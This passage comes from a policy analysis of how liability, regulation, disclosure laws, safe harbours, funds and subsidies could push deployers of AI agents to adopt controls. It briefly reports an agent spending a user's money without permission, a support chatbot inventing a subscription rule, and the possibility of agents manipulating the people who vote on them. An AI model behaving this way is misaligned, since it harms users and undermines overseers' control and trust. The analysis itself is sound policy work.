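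Devices released during and after the lawsuits also appeared safer, because deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of their reported problems. Galasso and Luo could not calculate the risk per patient because they had no figures on how many patients used each device. Doctors may also have avoided using the disputed types of device in their sickest patients.

This study also shows how much liability depends on public information. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of medical device problems in a database the public couldn't see. More public reports made a lawsuit more likely, but hidden reports had no such effect. If deployers' incident reports stay private, liability for AI agents may be similarly weak.

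Like DuPont, a model developer supplies many industries, may earn little from any one of them, and usually has more money than the small companies that use its product. If courts made developers pay for every medical error by a clinic's AI agent, a developer might ban medical use. Clinics would then have few options besides open-weight models.

The 1998 exemption would be harder to copy. DuPont sold a raw material and had no control over it afterwards, whereas a developer can update its model, watch for misuse and improve its safeguards. A developer exempt from liability would have less reason to do any of this. AI also changes faster, so a seven-year lawsuit over an agent would outlast many generations of models.

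### Breach notification laws

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state began requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data. Supporters expected victims to protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and companies to improve security to avoid embarrassment.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws cut identity theft by 6.1%. It used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, and compared states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Earlier drafts make this result less secure. A 2008 draft found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. A later draft put the overall reduction at 5.7%, but the effect was clear about a year after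 a law took effect and not at six or eighteen months.

The complaints also include thefts that didn't involve companies, such as those that began with a stolen wallet. If breaches caused 35% of identity theft, a 6.1% fall in all complaints would mean about 17% fewer thefts from breaches. That would be a large effect for a letter that many people ignore. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

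*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) covers a longer period and examines the laws' provisions separately. It uses synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law changed.

| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| First notification law of any kind | 5.6% fall |
| Company must tell a state regulator | 9.6% fall |
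| Company must notify within a fixed time | 9.3% fall |
| Company must tell credit reporting agencies | 7.7% fall |
| Victims may sue | 3.4% fall |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | 4.9% rise |

Telling a regulator seems to work better than telling only the victims, perhaps because a regulator has the staff and expertise to act. The increase in the last row is puzzling. Extra notices might have led more people to report thefts without causing more thefts, though Kesari finds little evidence for this. The effects behind these averages also varied widely between states, and for some provisions the comparison states were a poor match just before the law changed.

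Evidence on companies' own behaviour is mixed. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) found a significant fall, and found that companies under the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weak IT controls. The laws bring previously hidden breaches to light, so a real improvement could look like no change, which might explain the first result. The same bias makes the second result harder to dismiss, since breaches would have had to fall by enough to outweigh the extra reporting.

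*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) avoided the problem by measuring a control directly. It tracked the web server software of 213,810 companies, since companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. After California passed the first notification law in 2002, companies based there ran software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, an average improvement of only about ten days. This may understate the effect because the comparison group included companies elsewhere that had Californian customers, which the law also covered.

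Companies have less reason to improve their security if they don't lose customers after a breach. In 2014, criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared debit-card sales over 20 weeks at 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the company's main rival, within three miles and 114 that did not. They found no sign that sales fell more at the stores near a Lowe's, where angry customers could have switched more easily.

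The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a relative fall of up to about 16%. The count of store visits is more informative and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Because the study compares two groups of stores, it would not detect customers leaving both at the same rate. Hydari and colleagues cite an earlier study of another retailer in which customers affected by a breach did spend less, though the effect faded and many switched to a sales channel that had not been breached.

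Investors may respond more than shoppers do. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that the notification laws lowered companies' cost of equity, the return shareholders demand, and made companies more likely to invest more in cybersecurity. But according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*, markets reacted little when 3,440 listed companies had to describe their cybersecurity governance in their 2024 annual reports. Investors may learn much less from a description of a company's arrangements than from a report of a failure.

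The most useful lesson for AI agents is probably that reports should go to a regulator. A regulator that hears about 400 hijacked refunds can look for the same fault at other retailers, which an individual customer cannot do. But companies can miss even a fairly clear event like a data breach, as Home Depot did for months until a journalist revealed it. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds may leave nothing anyone would recognise as an incident. A disclosure law for agents would therefore need to define precisely what to report, and the definition would need regular updates as agents take on new tasks.

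### Card networks, browsers and other gatekeepers

The card industry published the first version of its common security standard in December 2004, as Murciano-Goroff notes. Card networks can require shops to follow their security rules in order to accept cards, and few large shops could survive without card payments. In principle, the threat of losing those payments is much stronger than the threat of a fine of a few thousand dollars.

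The Home Depot breach shows a limit to that threat. Nearly ten years after the standard appeared, criminals used a supplier's stolen login to get into the company's network and install malicious software on its tills. Home Depot kept taking cards, and the debit-card records in the study of its sales run until mid-November, more than two months after the breach became public. Excluding a retailer with about $80bn a year in store sales would have been expensive for the card networks too. One breach doesn't show that the standard failed, since the standard may have prevented many others. Economists could study the notification laws by comparing states that adopted them at different times, but such a comparison is harder for a worldwide standard.

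Web browsers check a much simpler control, which is whether a website encrypts its connection. Since July 2018, Google's Chrome has labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". The check is instant and automatic, so a website's owner cannot negotiate an exception and nobody has to pay an auditor. Encryption has become normal on the web, but the warnings may not be the main reason. Free encryption certificates had been available since 2015, so complying became cheaper at about the same time as the pressure to comply rose. The control is also narrow, because encryption stops eavesdroppers but does not ensure that the website itself is trustworthy.

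Safety regulators can also be gatekeepers. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout a program's life so that the authorities can audit it. They argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, though they offer no comparison that would test the claim. The power to refuse access achieves little if the regulator looks only at paperwork. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

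Some controls on an AI agent are as easy to check as encryption, while others require an inspection. Possible controls for the retailer's agents include the following:

| Control | How an outsider could check it | Who could refuse access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Automatically, at each contact | Banks, websites |
| Limit on each refund | Automatically, if the payment company enforces it | Payment company |
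| Delay before deletions | Automatically, if the cloud provider runs it | Cloud provider |
| Logs that the agent cannot edit | By inspection | Large customer, regulator |
| Stop signal that reaches every helper | In a timed drill | Large customer, regulator |
| Attentive human approver | With planted test cases | Large customer, regulator |

The first three could spread the way encryption did, especially if a payment company or cloud provider built them into its service and made them cheap. That company could also tighten them whenever attackers found a way around them, without waiting for a new law. The last three are closer to the card standard, because a deployer can pass an inspection and then let the control lapse.

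A few model developers supply most deployers, so they could act as gatekeepers, but a developer usually cannot see whether the retailer has a refund limit or a working stop signal. It would also lose income from every customer it turned away, as a card network would, and the customer could move to a less demanding developer or an open-weight model.

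## Which levers work together, and what do they cost?

A government that wants deployers to build better controls can combine levers, and the best mix depends on the deployment. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which became a standard journal article in 1984, compares liability with regulation by asking four questions:

- Who knows more about the risk, the firm or the regulator?
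- Could the firm pay for all the harm it might cause?
- Would its victims sue?
- Which system costs less to run?

Liability works well for everyday accidents. The owner of a tree knows better than any official whether it might fall on a neighbour's garage, can usually pay for the damage, and can expect a claim from the neighbour. Health and environmental hazards often call for regulation, because judging them takes scientific expertise, the damage may exceed a firm's assets, and harm such as cancer may appear decades after its cause.

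Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, since courts act only after harm, while a regulator also has to check firms that never cause any. But lawsuits can be expensive. Suppose 1,000 deployers have good controls and 2% of them cause an accident each year. Inspecting 100 of them a year at $50,000 each costs $5m. Liability is cheaper only if the 20 resulting lawsuits cost less than $250,000 each on average, counting lawyers, courts and the parties' own time.

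### Three deployments

| | Customer-service agent | Hospital diagnosis system | Agent moving money between banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The company | The hospital knows its patients, a regulator can compare hospitals | A regulator can see links that no single bank sees |
| Can the deployer pay? | Usually | Usually, with insurance | Perhaps not, if the failure spreads |
| Will victims sue? | Rarely, over small sums | Often, if they can show the cause | Banks might, but others who lose money may not know why |
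| Which is cheaper to run? | Liability | Either, since hospitals already face inspections | Regulation, since supervisors already examine banks |
| Best starting point | Liability, with group claims | Both | Regulation, with liability added |

Some customer-service failures need no government response. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a support chatbot at Cursor that invented a limit of one device per subscription. Many customers cancelled, and the company apologised and paid refunds, so it had its own reasons to fix the chatbot. But when OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, the loss was too small to justify a lawsuit. If many people lost such sums, a group claim would be the practical remedy.

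A serious misdiagnosis is worth suing over, but the patient has to show that the AI system made the illness worse. A regulator could require tests before use and look for the same error across many hospitals. Liability would still encourage each hospital to take precautions that suit its own patients and staff.

Harm from payments between banks is the hardest to trace to its cause and the hardest for the liable party to pay for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a single harmful order can have several causes, including a misleading web page, the software that retrieved it, the model, the agent's permissions and a review schedule that let the order repeat. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair.

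In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel (2023) applied Shavell's questions to ChatGPT and found that most favoured liability. The developer knew more than regulators, and rules for a cross-border service would be expensive to enforce. The exception was the threat of lawsuits, because misinformation can do a little harm to each of many people, who may then have little reason to sue. The same model could power all three deployments in the table, so a rule based on the model alone would treat them too much alike.

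### How two weak levers can close the gap

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows how liability and regulation work together. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could cause, from $10,000 to $100,000. A firm that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−x/10). The regulator knows only the average harm, $55,000, so the best single standard it can set is $86.12 of care. That is too much for the firms that could cause the least harm and too little for those that could cause the most.

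Liability leads dangerous firms to spend more on safety than safer ones, so it allows a lower regulatory standard. Without liability, the best standard is $86.12 of safety spending. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70. That standard affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability already leads the rest to spend more. If firms have $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to push any firm past $86.12, so the standard stays there and liability adds nothing.

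In the $2 million example, a modest increase in liability halves the fine that the deployer has to face.

| Internalised share | Saved by controls | Shortfall | Fine needed at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.8m | $1.2m | $12m |
| 35% | $1.4m | $0.6m | $6m |
| 50% | $2.0m | $0 | None |

This helps where the law limits fines. If the maximum fine is $3m, its expected cost at a 10% chance of detection is $0.3m, and an internalised share of 42.5% covers the rest.

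A safety floor can also raise the internalised share by itself, because victims win more often against a firm that violated it. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, which gives firms a reason to do more than the rule requires.

The levers can also weaken each other. Sarel warns that a regulator may do less because it expects lawsuits to deter firms. If the detection rate in the 35% row fell to 5%, the expected cost of the $6m fine would fall to $0.3m, and the deployer would stop building. Some combinations are also redundant. In Burnat and Davidson's model, for example, easier switching adds nothing when audits are strong.

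### When penalties add up to too much

Suppose a deployer with old software would have to pay $5m a year for controls that save society $4m, so it shouldn't build them. Under full liability it wouldn't, because the controls would save it only $4m. But adding a $12m fine for lacking the controls, with a 10% chance of detection, would raise its expected saving to $5.2m. It would then build them, and society would lose $1m a year. Customers who refused to buy without the controls would add to the pressure.

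| Pressure on the deployer | Worth of controls to it | If they cost $2m | If they cost $3m | If they cost $5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% liability and a $6m fine | $2.0m | Builds | Doesn't build, wrongly | Doesn't build |
| Full liability | $4.0m | Builds | Builds | Doesn't build |
| Full liability and a $12m fine | $5.2m | Builds | Builds | Builds, wrongly |

The weaker combination is just enough for a deployer whose controls cost $2m, but not for one whose controls cost $3m. To get all three cases right, the levers together should be worth $4m, the amount of harm that the controls prevent.

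*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) suggests reaching that total by making liability as strong as possible, because liability ties what a firm pays to the harm it actually causes. A tax would then cover only the expected harm that escapes lawsuits. If liability covers 35% of the harm, the tax would be $3.25m a year without controls and $0.65m with them. Controls would therefore save a firm $2.6m in tax and $1.4m in liability, or $4m in total. This requires the tax authority to know which firms have controls. A flat tax would discourage firms from deploying too widely but give them no reason to make each deployment safer.

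### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces or removes the liability of a firm that meets a standard. Haykel describes two American proposals from 2025. California's SB 813 would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers, who would gain a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish details of how the systems work and fail, and the professionals would bear responsibility.

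A safe harbour is worth only as much to a deployer as the liability it removes. If controls brought complete immunity in the $2 million example, a deployer with a 20% share would save $1 million a year, half of what the controls cost. The saving would cover the full cost at a 40% share, compared with a 50% share under ordinary liability. The safe harbour therefore increases care mainly among deployers with shares between 40% and 50%.

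Immunity can also remove the incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a deployer that already has controls could spend another $0.3m a year to cut its remaining chance of a $50m accident from 2% to 1%. This would prevent $0.5m of expected harm. A fully liable deployer would pay for it, but an immune one would save nothing by doing so. Sarel warns that firms in this position would "only just comply", even where doing more is cheap.

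Haykel suggests limiting the protection. A cap on damages keeps some incentive, but in this example the cap must be at least $30m to make the extra precaution worthwhile. Alternatively, immunity could apply only to claims from customers who chose the product. This is better for a retailer's agent, because shoppers whose bank details leak can't negotiate for controls as a business customer can.

The certifier may be a weak point. Haykel worries that private certifiers would compete for clients by being lenient, and that the attorney general would lack the expertise to notice. New AI capabilities could also make an audit obsolete within weeks. Certification would be voluntary, so the riskiest developers could stay out.

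Complete immunity from liability can still be right when courts make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) considers activities that bring more benefit to society than to the firms undertaking them. Suppose a hospital earns $0.5m a year from a safe AI system that brings $4m of total benefit and $1m of expected harm. Extra controls would not reduce this harm, but courts wrongly find the hospital negligent in 60% of accidents. Its expected damages are then $0.6m, so it drops the system and society loses $3m a year. Certifying the system as safe and exempting the hospital from liability would make the system worth keeping.

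But regulators make mistakes too. Suppose they sometimes certify an unsafe system that causes $5m of expected harm without controls. If the system brings $6m of benefit, society still gains, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer would keep full immunity. If it brings only $4m, certification should reduce the damages owed but not eliminate them. They think full immunity might suit some very valuable medicines but not cars or aircraft.

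Deployers may already have a partial safe harbour without any special law. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed official guidance will only have to fix the problem. In practice, this turns a strict duty to achieve a result into something closer to due diligence.

An expiry date could stop a safe harbour from protecting outdated controls. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose temporary computing licences for agents, with a cap on the deployer's liability while the agent stays within certified limits. People affected by an agent would contribute money either to keep it running or to stop it. The formula for each side is

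support = (sum of the square roots of contributions)²

Many small contributors can outweigh one rich one. For example, five supporters who give 4 each have a combined weight of 100, while one objector who gives 36 has a weight of 36. The proposal covers only reversible harm. An agent might also learn to manipulate the people voting on it, which Chandra and colleagues call the central open problem.

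### Paying victims without proving fault

Even good rules will miss some harms, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that legal scholars have paid too little attention to compensating the victims. A no-fault fund pays anyone who can show they suffered a covered harm. The US vaccine injury programme, which the industry finances, has paid more than $4bn since the 1980s. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow pilot that covers, for example, unauthorised payments above a minimum amount made by financial agents.

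A fund suits cases in which a million customers lose $50 each and nobody sues. But a flat levy, like a flat insurance premium, wouldn't reward firms for adopting controls and could drive the safest firms out of a voluntary fund. Administrators also lack the data to set fair levies, so Haykel wants a federal system for reporting AI incidents.

The American oil-spill fund offers a way to keep the incentive. It pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money. An AI fund could also pay victims, but seek to recover the money only from deployers without controls. A deployer with a 10% chance of a $50m accident would find $2m controls worthwhile if the fund recovered the full amount in at least 40% of cases. Victims would be paid whether or not the fund recovered the money. The fund couldn't recover $50m from a firm with $15m, so small firms would still need insurance.

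### Subsidies and public tools

A subsidy of $1.2m would also persuade the deployer in the $2m example to build controls, but it would not discourage deployments that aren't worth having. Suppose a deployer could launch in four countries, where its agents would earn $6m, $4m, $2.5m and $1.5m. In each country, controls cost $2m and cut expected harm from $5m to $1m. The deployer bears 20% of the harm unless the policy changes that share.

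| Policy | Countries it launches in | Controls | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | No | $6m loss |
| $1.2m subsidy per country | 4 | Yes | $2m gain |
| Fully enforced safety floor | 3 | Yes | $3.5m gain |
| Full liability | 2 | Yes | $4m gain |

The subsidy also has to come from taxes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer cite an estimate that each dollar of tax revenue costs the economy about 25 cents in lost activity, which would cut the subsidy's gain to $0.8m. Deployers that would have built controls anyway would collect it too. Still, a subsidy can reach firms that courts cannot, including those with too few assets to fear a lawsuit. (The table leaves out the cost of inspections and lawsuits.)

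Public provision makes most sense where free riding discourages private spending, as with test suites, warnings about new attacks and open-source monitoring tools. If public tools halved the cost of the controls to $1m, the shortfall would fall from $1.2m to $0.2m, and the fine needed with a 10% chance of detection from $12m to $2m.

Sharing information can also reduce the need for rules. In an extension of Shavell's model of using liability and regulation together, only the regulator knows whether an accident would cause an extra $0, $10,000 or $20,000 of harm. With strong liability, the best standard requires $0, $70 or $81 of care, respectively. Shavell assumes that such knowledge is too technical to share. But a regulator could share much of what it learns about attacks on agents, and deployers could act on it before a new standard was ready.

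### Adoption, small firms and competition

LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that rules imposed before any harm occurs have substantial up-front costs, which grow as the rules get stricter. *Operational Agency* cites an older argument that broad and unpredictable liability drove useful products off the market. Implant patents fell after DuPont and other suppliers withdrew, which gives that argument some support.

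Some slowing is desirable, however. Full liability stops two of the four launches in the table, and both would have cost more than they earned. The objection is stronger when a deployment has benefits that the deployer can't charge for. If the third launch also gave the public $1m of free benefit, it would be worthwhile, but a fully liable deployer still wouldn't go ahead. A subsidy for that benefit would correct this while leaving the deployer liable for the harm. Clearer standards would also help, because firms could judge their exposure in advance.

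Small firms have a fair complaint when controls cost the same whatever the size of the deployment. A deployer one-tenth the size of the one in the $2m example might cause $5m of harm. Controls would save society $0.4m a year, so a $2m package would be wasteful but a $0.3m one would be worthwhile. That firm should get simpler requirements, but a small company whose agent could cause $50m of harm should not. Sarel warns that the cost of liability could drive small AI companies out of the market and give rich ones more market power, although other scholars find this less convincing. Shared public tools would reduce the burden on small firms without shifting the cost to victims.

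Established suppliers could gain if deployers can meet a rule only by buying their products. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on robots and other physical AI, cites OECD findings that AI infrastructure markets can be highly concentrated, with barriers to entry and high switching costs. Regulators can limit this advantage by specifying results and publishing open standards, so that any supplier can show its stop signal works. Keeping liability alongside regulation also gives some protection against lobbying. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a large company would find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency, though industries have also lobbied to weaken liability law.

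Companies may also respond to strict rules by moving. Sarel points out that AI developers could shift their servers to another country, and that governments have little reason to pay for regulation that mostly protects people elsewhere. Sarel gives no figures on how often companies move. Moving is easier for a company that answers complaints by chatbot, which can run the service from almost anywhere, than for a hospital, which has to stay near its patients. Applying the rule based on where the affected customers live, not where the company operates, would remove most of the advantage of moving. A deployer that earns $6m a year from those customers wouldn't give them up to avoid controls with a net cost of $1.2m. The main weakness is enforcement, because a foreign firm with no local assets can ignore a fine or a judgment unless a bank, payment company or large customer refuses to deal with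 it.
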